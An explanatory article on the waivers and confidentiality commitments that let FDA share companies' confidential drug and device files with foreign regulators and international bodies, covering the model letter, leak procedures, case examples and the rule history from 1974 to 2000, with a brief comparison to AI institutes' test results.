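# Company waivers that let regulators share confidential files abroad, and what they imply for AI evaluation results

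## Why a regulator needs a company's consent to share its files

Before a company may sell a new medicine or a high-risk medical device in a country, it has to give that country's regulator a large confidential file on how the product works, how safe it is and how it is made. As a rule, the regulator may not share that file, even with a foreign regulator that is reviewing the same product. The company can lift this restriction by signing a waiver, a written consent that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an authorisation letter. Companies have signed waivers since the early 1990s, at first for single products and later as a condition of taking part in joint reviews. Governments that test advanced AI models now also hold confidential results, which other governments may want to see.

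FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam disagreed over whether to approve a drug called Yartemlea (narsoplimab). It treats thrombotic microangiopathy, a complication of stem cell transplants in which small blood clots form and damage organs. Its maker, Omeros, applied to both agencies, relying mainly on one study that gave the drug to 28 patients and had no comparison group. FDA approved it for adults and for children aged two and older. Its reviewers counted a response in 61% of the patients, meaning that their blood markers improved and that they either had better organ function or needed no transfusions. EMA's reviewers recommended refusal. The patients were also taking other medicines, according to EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Yartemlea (narsoplimab)* (2026), so nobody could tell what had made them better. The reviewers also objected to changes made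 during the study and to how the company had chosen the dose. In October, Omeros (2026) announced that EMA's committee had re-examined the application and again opposed approval.

The two agencies described slightly different evidence. Some patients had received the drug through an expanded access programme, which gives seriously ill people an unapproved medicine when they have no other option. FDA cited 19 of them and EMA cited 43. EMA also considered a comparison of survival times that FDA's announcement leaves out. An EMA reviewer might well want to know why FDA had used the smaller number, and an FDA reviewer might want to see exactly what was wrong with the dose. Neither agency could simply send the other the full file. Neither announcement mentions any exchange between the agencies, so the Yartemlea case is evidence of a disagreement, not of a refused request. The two agencies are also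 better placed to share information than most pairs of regulators, because they have had a confidentiality agreement since 2003.

Open disagreement of this kind is fairly rare. The National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* (2024), a chapter by an expert committee on drugs for rare diseases, counted 120 such drugs that both agencies approved between 2018 and 2022, 33 that only FDA approved and 6 that only EMA approved. Of the 33, only seven had been refused in Europe or withdrawn there by the company. In *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, Paul A. Martin and colleagues found a larger gap over a longer period. A third of 814 American rare-disease approvals from 2011 to 2023 had no European authorisation. They suspect many of those companies expected to make too little money from a European launch. In such cases the European regulator may have no file on the drug.

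### The file and the regulators who receive it

A drug application contains laboratory and animal tests, full reports of patient trials, the ingredients and their amounts, a description of the manufacturing process and the proposed label. A device application covers design, materials, bench tests and, for riskier devices, clinical evidence. While a product is still in trials, the regulator may also hold reports of unexpected reactions or device malfunctions, study protocols and the names of investigators, as FDA's *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995) noted. Regulators add their own reviews, which are no easier to share because they repeat the company's data, and American confidentiality rules also protect that data in any document the agency writes.

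FDA reviews both drugs and devices and makes the decision itself. EMA reviews medicines for the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but it only makes recommendations. A committee of experts nominated by the member states gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides. *Similar but not the same* (2024), a paper by the contract drug manufacturer Mabion, says that in practice the Commission never overrules a positive opinion. The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, Switzerland's Swissmedic, Health Canada and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration each authorise products for their own market.

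The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines, vaccines and diagnostics but does not license them. Its assessments give United Nations agencies and poorer countries some assurance of quality when they buy these products. FDA treats WHO as an international organisation that may receive confidential files, on terms close to those for a foreign regulator. But when FDA first opened its rules to such organisations, it expected that "in almost all instances" it would share confidential commercial information with them only with the company's consent.

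Each regulator decides separately, even after seeing another's file, because each applies its own law and answers to its own government and courts if a product does harm. The legal tests differ in ways that matter when a company has little data. American law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, which FDA has generally read as two well-controlled studies, or one study with confirmatory evidence. European law allows approval in "exceptional circumstances", when a company cannot collect comprehensive data, and the National Academies committee pointed out that FDA has no equivalent. The committee wanted the agencies to collaborate much more closely while keeping their sovereign authority. Staff of FDA and EMA already meet regularly in working groups on cancer, children's medicines and other subjects. Health Canada joined the group on children's medicines in 2010 and the Australian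 regulator in 2014, according to *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products*. EMA says explicitly that these groups do not make shared decisions.

### Confidential commercial information and trade secrets

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, divide a company's secrets into two classes. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its goods and that came out of innovation or substantial effort. It must have a "direct relationship" to production. The precise conditions under which Omeros produces and purifies narsoplimab, an antibody (a kind of protein) made in living cells, would be a natural example.

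Confidential commercial information is broader. It means valuable business data of a type that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. It includes unpublished trial results and plans to test a drug in a second disease. A rival could use both to decide what to develop next, though not to learn how to make the product.

The European categories do not match these exactly. The member states never agreed on a common definition. *Lack of proportionality*, an article on access to clinical data, reproduces the one EMA proposed, which covers any non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the owner's economic interest or competitive position. This definition depends on harm, whereas the American one depends on what companies customarily keep private. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* summarises EMA's draft guidance for its trial database, whose examples include the exact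 amounts of inactive ingredients, the synthesis of the active substance and undisclosed plans for other diseases. An American lawyer would probably call the first two trade secrets and the third confidential commercial information, but in Europe all three belong to one category.

One regulator can also publish a document that another keeps confidential. EMA generally publishes the clinical reports supporting a company's application after it has decided on the application. A waiver is therefore most useful while a review is still open, and for parts of a file that no agency publishes, such as manufacturing details.

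### Why disclosure can bring penalties

A company that wants to sell a drug must hand over its secrets, and in return the law restricts what officials may do with them. FDA said Congress let agencies withhold such material from the public to protect intellectual property and incentives for research. A competitor that obtained a manufacturing process could copy it, and one that learned early that reviewers disliked a certain trial design could change its own trial and catch up.

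The restriction applies to individuals as well as to the agency. FDA's internal manual *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) warns employees that the owner of improperly disclosed information may seek damages from the agency and its staff. Employees may also face criminal penalties under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the Trade Secrets Act, which provides for a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Under the manual, unauthorised disclosures include those made by telephone, to another American agency with no right to the material, or to a colleague of the intended recipient in an office that has signed no confidentiality commitment.

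Under the American rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, a foreign official has by default the same status as any member of the public. Once FDA has properly given a record to one member of the public, it must give the record to anyone who asks. Without an exception, sending a company's file to a foreign regulator would therefore let any competitor obtain it. Since 1993, FDA has adopted exceptions that prevent this if certain conditions are met. Some allow sharing without the company's consent, chiefly where FDA finds that sharing would serve public health. Even then, an official has reason to get consent, because a letter from the file's owner leaves little room to argue later that the disclosure was unlawful.

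Secrecy can also do harm. The National Academies committee argued that companies repeat each other's mistakes when they cannot learn why an application failed, and that patients with rare diseases then enter trials that were never likely to work. *Lack of proportionality* cites cases in which outsiders discovered a drug's harms only after they had obtained unpublished results. These arguments support making the information public, which goes further than a waiver does. Sharing between regulators lets a second group of experts review the evidence without revealing it to rivals. The remaining danger is a leak, which becomes slightly more likely with each new recipient.

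### Two promises from two different parties

A regulator usually needs a promise from the receiving authority and another from the company before it can share the company's files. The two are easy to confuse because both are short letters about confidentiality.

In a confidentiality commitment, the receiving authority states that it has the legal power to protect the information and promises not to disclose it unless the company gives written permission or the regulator that shared it confirms that it is no longer confidential. FDA cannot share non-public information with a counterpart until a commitment is in place, but according to FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, a commitment never requires anyone to share information.

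Regulators' confidentiality commitments differ in strength. EMA and the European Commission promised FDA that, if somebody requests American information under the EU's law on access to documents, they will rely in good faith on that law's exceptions to refuse. They can therefore protect the information only where those exceptions apply, as the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets them. In return, FDA made a firmer promise not to disclose European information publicly without written authorisation from its owner or a statement from the Europeans that it is no longer secret. Both texts state that they are not intended to create rights or obligations under international or other law. In practice, regulators keep the commitments because they could otherwise lose access to shared information. Under the FDA manual, a foreign counterpart must report a suspected leak within a day of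 discovering it, and FDA may then suspend sharing or propose ending the commitment.

The company gives the waiver to the regulator that already has the file. In FDA's template for such letters, the *Model Owner's Authorization*, the company identifies the product, the outside authority and the purpose of the sharing. The outside authority gets a copy but signs nothing, so the waiver places no duty on it. If it had made no commitment, the company would be relying on its goodwill, which is one reason FDA insists on the commitment first. FDA often has a commitment from a foreign regulator but no waiver for a particular drug, and must then find another legal ground for sharing the file or withhold it. Those other grounds are especially narrow for manufacturing trade secrets.

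| | Confidentiality commitment | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The receiving authority | The company that owns the information |
| Who receives it | The regulator that holds the file | The regulator that holds the file |
| Whom it binds | The receiving authority, which must protect what it gets | The company, which accepts the sharing it has authorised |
| Does it oblige the regulator to share? | No | No |

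### AI institutes

AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They examine, for instance, how much a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. Developers sometimes give them access before a model's release. The results may interest other governments, which may have no testers of their own and whose citizens can often use the same model as soon as it comes out. The comparison with medicines is imperfect, because a drug file consists mostly of data that the company produced and had to submit, whereas an AI institute records the results of its own tests, often using access that the developer granted by agreement. Whether the institute needs the developer's consent to share those results depends largely on the terms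 of that agreement.

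## What a waiver letter says and what protection the company keeps

FDA's waiver template, the *Model Owner's Authorization*, is about a page long. A company copies it onto its own letterhead, fills in the blanks and sends it to the FDA office that handles the product. Most of the clauses benefit FDA by giving it permission to share and some protection if the sharing goes badly. The company's protection depends on how narrowly it fills in the blanks and on confidentiality promises that the receiving authority has made separately.

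### The clauses of the model letter

The letter gives the application number, the product's name and the foreign authority's name, and identifies the company as the owner of trade secret information about the product. A company can only waive confidentiality for its own secrets. Ingredient suppliers sometimes file their manufacturing details directly with FDA so that the drug company never sees them. The drug company's letter presumably does not cover those details, and the template has no space for a second owner.

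Next, the company authorises FDA to share the information with the named authority "solely for the purpose of" whatever the company writes in the blank. For cancer drugs that several regulators review at the same time, FDA's *Project Orbis* page gives the purpose as the review by FDA and the named partner of the applications for that drug. FDA also wants a separate letter for each partner. "Solely" limits only FDA, since the letter does not bind the foreign authority.

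The description of the information is much broader. The template contains the words "any data or information regarding" the application, and the company adds only the application number. Those words could cover trial results, the manufacturing process, letters between the company and FDA, and material that the company submits after signing. To keep its manufacturing process out of the exchange, a company would have to change the wording, but for Project Orbis FDA instructs companies to use the broad version.

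The signatory also acknowledges that the information may include trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and authorises FDA to share it without deleting them. Without this consent, FDA staff would have to go through each document and black out whatever the law protects. Some material may still be redacted even with consent. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* describes the reviews that the agency can release to some foreign regulators when it has a letter on file as "minimally redacted".

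The company then agrees, in a single sentence, to hold FDA harmless for any injury the sharing causes. The signatory confirms that he or she has authority to consent for the company and gives a title, address and telephone number so that FDA can check. If the signatory lacked that authority, FDA might disclose the file without valid consent.

Finally, the company sends a copy to the foreign authority so that it knows it can ask for the file. Some regulators also want the copy for their own records. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, in its *Project Orbis* guidance, asks companies to submit the letter they gave FDA with their Australian application.

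One letter can support many transfers. FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) has 96 entries for officials who may approve sharing with foreign governments, and many entries cover both a director and deputies. Each official may approve a single disclosure or a series. The template does not require any of them to contact the company before or after a transfer.

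### Expiry, withdrawal and a record of what FDA sent

The template doesn't include an expiry date, a procedure for withdrawing consent, or a right for the company to see what FDA sent. Other documents cover some of these points, mostly for particular kinds of product.

For cancer drugs, FDA limits each letter to one application. If the company later files a supplement (a request to change an approved product or its uses), it needs a new letter citing the supplement's number. This limits the letter's scope but sets no end date. FDA says Project Orbis partners can keep discussing an application after approval, as needed. A company that wants its consent to end on a certain day would therefore have to write the date into the letter, and FDA could decline to share on those terms.

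FDA uses a much broader letter for HIV drugs in the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, an American programme that supports treatment in poorer countries. WHO assesses many of the same drugs, and FDA explains in its covering letter that it needs a company's written consent before it can give WHO any trade secrets. A company that signs FDA's *Sponsor's Authorization* gives that consent for every application it has submitted or will submit under the programme. It also lets FDA and WHO publish eleven details of each product, including the names and addresses of the factories, the shelf life and the storage conditions, and lets FDA publish the signed letter.

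In return, the company can exclude any single application by notifying FDA at the time the agency decides on it. FDA plans to share the information at that point, so the company can object first. The template gives the company no procedure for ending the whole arrangement.

The letter used between Australia and Fiji gives the company more protection. A supplier that wants to sell an Australian medicine in Fiji may need details that the Australian company will not give it, such as the exact formulation. The supplier can use the Fiji Ministry of Health and Medical Services' *Supplier request for Sponsor to authorise sharing of TGA regulatory information* (2025) to ask the company to let the two regulators share those details directly. The company addresses its letter to the Fijian regulator, which then requests the information from Australia. Under the standard wording, the Fijian regulator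 must not pass the information to anyone else and may use it only to check whether the product meets Fiji's requirements. The company can restrict the consent to one authorised supplier and add its own conditions.

| | FDA's general template | FDA's template for HIV drugs | Australia–Fiji template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | The application or supplement that the company cites | All the company's applications in the programme, including future ones | The products that the company lists |
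| Recipient | One named authority | One unit of WHO | Fiji's medicines regulator |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Withdrawal | No procedure | Company may exclude single applications | No procedure |
| Conditions on the recipient's use | None | None | No onward sharing, one permitted use, and any conditions the company adds |
| Promise to hold the regulator harmless | Yes | Yes | No |

A company could presumably withdraw its consent under FDA's general template by writing to the agency, since nothing in the letter makes the consent permanent. FDA would then lack consent for further transfers, but the foreign authority would still have what it had already received. Neither the Project Orbis instructions nor FDA's staff guide on leaks contains a procedure for getting that information back.

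The receiving authority's confidentiality commitment gives the company a little more protection. In Health Canada's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, signed in January 2025, two branches of the department promised to destroy FDA's information once they no longer need it for official purposes, subject to Canadian rules on keeping records. Health Canada therefore decides when it no longer needs the information, and a company's withdrawal of its waiver would not trigger destruction. The two branches also promised to give access only to staff who need the information for their duties, and to tell FDA if a court or legislature tries to obtain it. These promises supply much of what the waiver lacks, but Health Canada made them to FDA, not to the company.

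A company that read only its own letter might miss one exception. Health Canada promised to protect trade secrets until the company gives written permission or American authorities declare a public health emergency relevant to the information. Another clause of the same document bars public disclosure of trade secrets unless the owner authorises it or FDA states that they are no longer confidential. It is unclear how the two clauses fit together.

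### What happens after a leak

FDA's staff guide of January 2023, *Confidentiality Commitments*, also sets out the steps to take after a foreign regulator leaks a file. The foreign regulator must report the leak within a day. Health Canada's commitment allows one business day, so a leak discovered on a Friday could go unreported until Monday. The regulator should also assess how serious the leak is and describe what it has done about it. FDA still lists the guide in its index of such guides, *General Administration, Volume III*.

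FDA then decides whether to stop sharing with that regulator while it investigates. Meanwhile, it asks the regulator to contact whoever received the information, explain that it is confidential, and ask them to return or destroy every copy and confirm this in writing. If the recipient refuses, FDA staff consult the agency's lawyers.

If trade secrets or confidential commercial information leak, FDA asks the foreign regulator to notify the company, but the guide has no deadline for doing so. The foreign regulator should avoid naming the employee who leaked the information or the person who received it. If the company asks FDA for either name, staff must consult the agency's lawyers and internal investigators before answering.

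Protecting an employee's name is understandable, particularly if the leak was an honest mistake. Withholding the recipient's name harms the company more. If the recipient works for a competitor, the company may want a court order to stop the competitor from using the information, and it can hardly seek one against somebody it cannot identify. FDA's rule for when it leaks a foreign regulator's file is more generous to that regulator, because FDA may tell it who received the file. FDA asks the regulator to contact the affected companies and is not required to contact them itself.

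The guide includes a sample letter to the company, written as if from FDA, with a copy of the leaked records enclosed. The waiver gives the company no right to a list of what FDA shared, so this may be the first time the company sees exactly which documents went abroad, though it sees only the leaked ones.

FDA also keeps an internal leak tracker that records whether each foreign regulator has a clean history, has leaked before or is currently receiving nothing. This would help a company decide whether to sign a waiver, but the guide provides only for FDA staff to see it.

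### The promise to hold FDA harmless

Holding somebody harmless roughly means promising not to make them pay for a loss. The company's promise covers "any injury" that results when FDA shares the information with the named authority. But FDA warns its staff that a company may seek damages for improper disclosure.

The promise and the warning are compatible if "improperly" means outside the company's consent. If FDA sends the right file to the right authority for the stated purpose, the disclosure is proper, and the company has given up its claim against FDA for any resulting harm. If FDA sends the file to a different authority or publishes it by mistake, the injury comes from sharing that the company did not authorise, so the promise should not apply.

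FDA has published a company's secrets by mistake. Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, made the thyroid drug Unithroid. Judge Rogers (2005) recounted in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* that FDA approved the drug in August 2000 and the next day posted details of its manufacture online without the company's consent. The company noticed in December, and FDA took until late January to remove everything. The company sued for more than $1.3 billion. A lower court dismissed the case, but the appeals court allowed claims for misappropriating trade secrets and breaching a confidential relationship to proceed.

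The appeals court did not decide whether FDA owed the company anything. At that stage it had to assume the company's allegations were true, and it set aside FDA's argument that no competitor had used the information. But the decision supports the warning in the staff guide, because it means a company can at least bring such a claim.

A waiver would have changed the legal argument in the Unithroid case. The American government is generally immune from claims over policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement. Both sides in the case seemed to accept that publishing trade secrets was not such a decision, because federal law prohibited it. A waiver lifts that prohibition for the sharing it covers, so FDA officials can choose whether to send the file. Government lawyers could then argue that the government is immune from claims over that choice. A company might therefore lose a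 claim over authorised sharing even if its letter contained no promise to hold FDA harmless.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals took legal action after FDA disclosed information, including how fast its drugs dissolve, to competitors seeking approval for generic versions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful Taking* (2024), Vanda claimed that the government had taken its property and breached an implied contract. A company that had signed a waiver would probably struggle to make either argument about sharing that the letter covered, because it had agreed to that sharing in writing.

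The template is less clear about who bears the loss when FDA shares a file properly and the foreign authority then leaks it. FDA would probably argue that its sharing caused the injury, because the foreign authority would otherwise have had nothing to leak, and the words "any injury" help that argument. The company could respond that the leak caused the injury and that it never agreed to a leak. The company's best case would be one in which FDA had been careless, for example by continuing to send files to a regulator that it knew had leaked before. The template does not mention negligence, so a court would have to decide whether the company had given up a negligence claim too.

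The promise protects only FDA. The company can still take legal action against the foreign authority, the employee or the person who received the leak, but it would need grounds in the law of the country concerned. The confidentiality commitment is unlikely to provide them, because Health Canada's commitment and those between FDA and the Europeans are not intended to create legal rights.

### An invented example

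Suppose a company called Harrow Lane has developed ostrelinib, a tablet for lung cancer. It has applied to both FDA and Health Canada, which want to review the drug together. In its waiver letter, Harrow Lane names itself as the owner and Health Canada as the recipient, and gives the purpose as the two agencies' review of the ostrelinib applications. It describes the information to be shared as "any data or information regarding NDA 999001", the number of its FDA application. Its head of regulatory affairs signs the letter and sends Health Canada a copy. FDA may now send Health Canada the trial results and the manufacturing process without deleting anything confidential.

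Two years later, Harrow Lane files a supplement asking FDA to approve ostrelinib for patients at an earlier stage of the disease. FDA's instructions for cancer drugs require the company to sign a new letter citing the supplement rather than rely on the old one, even though the new data also concern the drug in NDA 999001. The general template suggests the same rule for other drugs, since it lets a company cite the supplement number instead of the original application number.

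Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, then asks FDA for the original file. The letter does not cover this either, because it names only Health Canada. A confidentiality commitment between Swissmedic and FDA would not change that, though FDA might have another legal ground for sharing part of the file. Health Canada also cannot forward its copy, because it promised to keep the information within two of its branches unless FDA authorises wider access in writing.

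Next, Health Canada receives an application for a rival's very similar tablet, and one of its reviewers wants to compare the rival's manufacturing process with Harrow Lane's. The letter would not allow FDA to send more of Harrow Lane's file for this purpose, but the reviewer may already have everything needed. The letter does not bind Health Canada, which promised only that staff would have access for their duties and "in accordance with authorized uses". Comparing the two products is probably not an authorised use. But if the information never leaves the reviewer's branch, probably no one has made an unauthorised disclosure as FDA's guide defines it, and Harrow Lane would be unlikely to find out.

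Finally, an employee of Health Canada emails the manufacturing process to a consultant who works for the rival. The waiver letter covered FDA's original transfer but not the email, which breaks Health Canada's commitment. Health Canada must report the leak to FDA within one business day of discovering it, and should ask the consultant to delete the file. Harrow Lane should receive a notice that describes the leak without identifying the employee or the consultant. Harrow Lane's promise to hold FDA harmless would probably defeat a claim against FDA, unless the agency had been careless. The company could still sue the consultant if it could identify them.

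## 1974 to 2017: American rules on sharing with and without consent

In 1974, FDA issued rules on which of its records the public could see under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone request government documents. Foreign governments had suggested that FDA and their regulators exchange unpublished safety and effectiveness data in confidence. FDA declined. With few exceptions, it would treat foreign officials like any other member of the public.

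FDA planned to release full summaries of the safety and effectiveness data for approved drugs, and selected summaries for drugs in trials or under review if the trials were already public knowledge. It concluded that these summaries, which foreign regulators could also read, would "adequately satisfy the need for international exchange". FDA quoted this passage when it revised the rules in 1995. A summary may well be enough for a regulator that only wants to know why FDA approved a drug, but a regulator reviewing the same drug needs more, because its questions are often about individual patients or particular analyses.

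The exceptions mostly concerned investigations. FDA could send foreign counterparts its records of suspected offences without having to publish them, and it could protect any company secrets they volunteered in return. But it could not send them unpublished data from a drug application.

### The review of ddI

The restrictions were an obstacle when FDA and the Canadian regulator were both reviewing ddI, a Bristol-Myers Squibb HIV drug sold as Videx. The two governments avoided them through "special, one-time agreements", according to *FDA Could Share "Confidential" Information With Foreign Governments*, an article in the drug regulation trade newsletter The Pink Sheet. Both countries approved the drug in October 1991. The article does not describe the agreements' terms, so it is unclear what Bristol-Myers Squibb had to sign.

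In a June 1992 notice, FDA cited the case as a reason to change the rules, saying the restrictions had hindered the exchange with Canada and could have delayed approval. Apparently they didn't delay it, which suggests that regulators could already share a file if they cared enough about the drug to negotiate a special arrangement, though they could hardly do that for every application.

The notice proposed that FDA stop counting foreign officials as members of the public. FDA could then send them confidential commercial information from pending and approved applications, and its own reviews, once their government had guaranteed in writing to protect the material. The proposal covered medical devices, animal drugs and food additives as well as medicines. According to The Pink Sheet, FDA would need a company's consent, "in the form of a waiver", only for trade secrets.

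FDA received 22 comments, 15 of them from manufacturers and three from manufacturers' associations. The final rule took effect in December 1993 and described the safeguards more explicitly, according to The Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* (1993). A foreign government's guarantee was no longer enough for FDA to share confidential commercial information, and FDA also needed the company's consent or one of two substitutes for it.

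### The three grounds for sharing

The 1993 rule, now section 20.89 of FDA's regulations, has two steps. First, FDA must have a confidentiality commitment from the receiving authority. Under the procedure FDA described in 1995, a responsible foreign official signs this commitment only after learning how important confidentiality is to FDA. The official must also understand that a disclosure could be a crime and would seriously jeopardise further dealings between the two agencies.

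FDA must then establish at least one of three grounds for sharing. The simplest is the company's written authorisation, the waiver. If FDA has a waiver, it does not have to show that sharing would benefit the public.

FDA can also share without consent if it finds that disclosure would be in the interest of public health. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, ties this interest to "the foreign government's possessing information" about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation. This phrase could mean that the foreign government already has useful information to offer, or that the public would be safer if the foreign government had what FDA knows. FDA's examples fit the second reading better. They include a company that has deliberately deceived regulators, and findings from an FDA investigation that another government could use in its work.

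Suppose FDA inspectors discover that a company invented some patients' results in a trial it has also used to apply for approval in Australia. The company is unlikely to sign a waiver letting FDA tell the Australian regulator. If the regulator has committed to keeping the information confidential, FDA can find that disclosure is in the interest of public health and send it the inspectors' findings with the unpublished trial data. FDA does not have to tell the company before or afterwards.

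The remaining ground applies to a foreign scientist who comes to FDA for a joint review or long-term training. The scientist can read confidential material on FDA's premises, but FDA keeps physical control of it. FDA must also find that the review is in the interest of public health. The scientist signs a personal promise of confidentiality and declares no financial interest in the industry that would disqualify an outside adviser to FDA. This is a sensible arrangement for very sensitive files, but a regulator can't send a scientist to Washington for every drug it reviews.

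| Ground for sharing | Does the company have to agree? | Can FDA share confidential commercial information? | Can FDA share manufacturing trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's written authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the authorisation expressly covers them |
| Public-health finding | No | Yes | No |
| Visiting scientist | No | Yes, on FDA's premises | Yes, on FDA's premises, if the review or training requires it |

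### Manufacturing trade secrets

FDA said in 1993 that the exchange of trade secrets was not the focus of its rule. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits the agency from disclosing manufacturing methods and processes that are trade secrets, and FDA could not override that prohibition by regulation. The rule therefore excludes those secrets unless whoever submitted them gives express written authorisation. The exception for visiting scientists depends on a different section of the same act, which allows joint reviews and training.

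Under the rule, whose consent is needed also depends on the type of information. To share confidential commercial information, FDA needs authorisation from the company behind the product application, but to share manufacturing secrets, it needs authorisation from whoever submitted them. A drug company's waiver would therefore not cover a process that an ingredient supplier had filed itself.

This treatment of trade secrets makes sense if the main danger is a leak to a competitor. It is less helpful when something has gone wrong in a factory, because a foreign regulator may then need to know how the company makes the product, and the company may have good reasons to withhold that information. FDA could share the company's complaint records or unpublished test results on public-health grounds, but it would have to ask the company for consent to share the manufacturing process.

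### Neupogen and Proleukin

Some commenters on the 1992 proposal thought FDA did not need a new rule. In reply, FDA cited two biotechnology medicines, Amgen's Neupogen and Chiron's Proleukin. The Pink Sheet quoted the agency as saying that their approval times in Europe and the United States had "varied significantly because of constraints on sharing data across national boundaries".

This is weak evidence as it stands. The quotation leaves out how long either drug was delayed, where, and what information would have shortened the delay. Approval times can also differ because a company applies in one place first, or because reviewers disagree about the same data, as they later did over Yartemlea. Sharing would probably have saved time if European reviewers had wanted an analysis that only FDA had, but it would have made no difference if they wanted another trial. Amgen and Chiron could also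 have sent European regulators their own data, though not FDA's internal reviews.

ddI is the better example for FDA's purposes, because there the agencies had evidently wanted to exchange something and had to make special arrangements to do it. But the drug reached both markets in the same month. None of the three cases demonstrates that the old rules kept a medicine from patients for any particular length of time.

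### Objections to secrecy

In 1995, FDA gave officials of American states access on similar terms, and allowed itself to exchange draft rules and other internal documents with both state and foreign officials. Ten of the 20 comments on the proposal opposed it. Five came from people who feared leaks of company secrets, and five from people who objected to secrecy itself. Two commenters argued that an agency with no role in national security should not keep any of its communications from the public.

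FDA replied that it already withheld confidential commercial information from the public, so sharing it with another government would not reduce anyone's access. It added that if each exchange did lead to publication, companies would have to refuse requests for sharing, or might even stop submitting confidential information. The argument is convincing about companies' willingness to consent. A company may accept one more reader who has promised confidentiality, but it has good reason to refuse if its competitors could read the file too.

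FDA also said that these exchanges would "not be a routine occurrence". That was more plausible in 1995, before regulators began to review drugs together.

### The poisoned paracetamol in Haiti

The 1993 rule covered foreign governments but not international organisations. This mattered when nearly 90 children in Haiti died of kidney failure. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional body for the Americas, was helping Haiti's health ministry find the cause, which turned out to be contaminated liquid paracetamol made in Haiti. FDA examined the manufacturer, collected samples and tested them in its laboratories.

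FDA then wrote an inspection report that contained some confidential commercial information. PAHO asked for a copy, and FDA could not give it one. FDA said in the Federal Register (2000) that the number of dead and sick children was still rising at the time of the investigation. Officials did not yet know for certain where the contamination came from or whether it had affected other medicines. FDA gave PAHO the information only after learning that someone else had made it public.

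A waiver from the manufacturer might not have solved the problem, because the rule did not provide for sharing with PAHO on any ground. FDA could in principle have sent the report to Haiti's health ministry under the public-health ground, if the ministry had made a confidentiality commitment. PAHO was doing much of the same work but was not a government. FDA does not claim that the delay caused any deaths, and it does not say how long PAHO waited.

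In July 1998, FDA proposed to let international organisations receive confidential commercial information on the same terms as foreign governments. It also wanted to relax a requirement, in place since 1995, that foreign agencies sign a confidentiality commitment even to see FDA's own draft rules. Some officials had hesitated to sign because they did not know who in their government had the authority, or because they worried that a signature might create a treaty that their legislature would have to approve. FDA dropped the requirement for its own drafts, since a leak would harm only the agency, but kept it for companies' information.

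### What companies objected to in 2000

The FDA received four comments on the 1998 proposal. A foreign government supported it, and pharmaceutical companies and a trade association opposed it in the other three. The final rule took effect in May 2000 with a few concessions to the companies, but none gave them control over sharing.

The critics doubted that an organisation like PAHO needed companies' secrets. They said it had no power to enforce anything and perhaps no role in harmonising standards, which FDA's definition required of qualifying organisations. FDA answered that PAHO had clearly needed the information in Haiti. But it accepted the point about the definition, because PAHO had been coordinating a public health effort there, not harmonising standards. FDA therefore widened the definition to cover such work.

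The critics had more success on private bodies. One pointed out that employees of non-governmental organisations might not be "legally or morally bound" to protect what they received, so FDA agreed to limit the rule to organisations that governments had established by law, treaty or similar action. FDA refused to hold a public consultation on each organisation or to require formal applications, because the United States already belonged to the likely recipients, such as WHO and PAHO, and knew their charters. It also thought the extra work unjustified when it would have the company's consent in almost all cases.

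Another objection was that foreign competitors would benefit, and American companies would get nothing in return, if FDA routinely gave secrets to international organisations. Poorer countries rely most on these organisations in a health crisis, one critic argued, and many of those countries had weak protection for intellectual property. FDA replied that it had never proposed routine sharing, and that an organisation's confidentiality commitment would prevent it from simply passing a file on to a government. If the organisation planned from the start to pass the file on, both it and the government had to make commitments to FDA first. FDA added that most exchanges so far had been with other developed countries.

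That answer covers deliberate onward sharing but does less about carelessness or theft. One critic asked how FDA would enforce a promise made by an international organisation. FDA said it would stop cooperating with any organisation that broke its promise. It added that the President can withdraw the legal immunities that bodies such as WHO have in the United States, and that an employee who deliberately leaked a file might not have immunity. On the last point, it cited a court's refusal to protect United Nations employees from prosecution for espionage.

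FDA could stop sharing, which would matter to an organisation that needed its files. A President seems very unlikely to strip WHO of its immunities because someone there leaked a drug's formula. Neither measure would compensate the company. FDA said that a company could sue an organisation without such immunity, but WHO and PAHO both had it.

### Why FDA refused to promise consent or notice

The companies' main request was that FDA always obtain consent before giving confidential commercial information to an international organisation. One critic argued that FDA had no obligation to weigh the public interest against a company's interest in confidentiality. FDA refused to require consent in every case, for the reasons it had given in 1993. A company might have committed fraud, or FDA might have discovered something in an investigation that another government needed. Sharing such information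 could help keep counterfeit, contaminated or unapproved products off the market in both countries, but a dishonest company could block warnings about its own product if its consent were always required.

If FDA would not always ask for consent, the critics wanted it at least to tell the company in writing what it had shared and why public health required it. They also wanted only the head of the agency to approve such disclosures. FDA rejected all of this. It had let more junior officials approve sharing with foreign governments since 1994, which had made exchanges more efficient. It said a written notice might alert a manufacturer that a foreign government was about to act against its product. A notice would also be pointless when FDA was helping a government tell genuine products from fakes, because the genuine manufacturer would already know the information.

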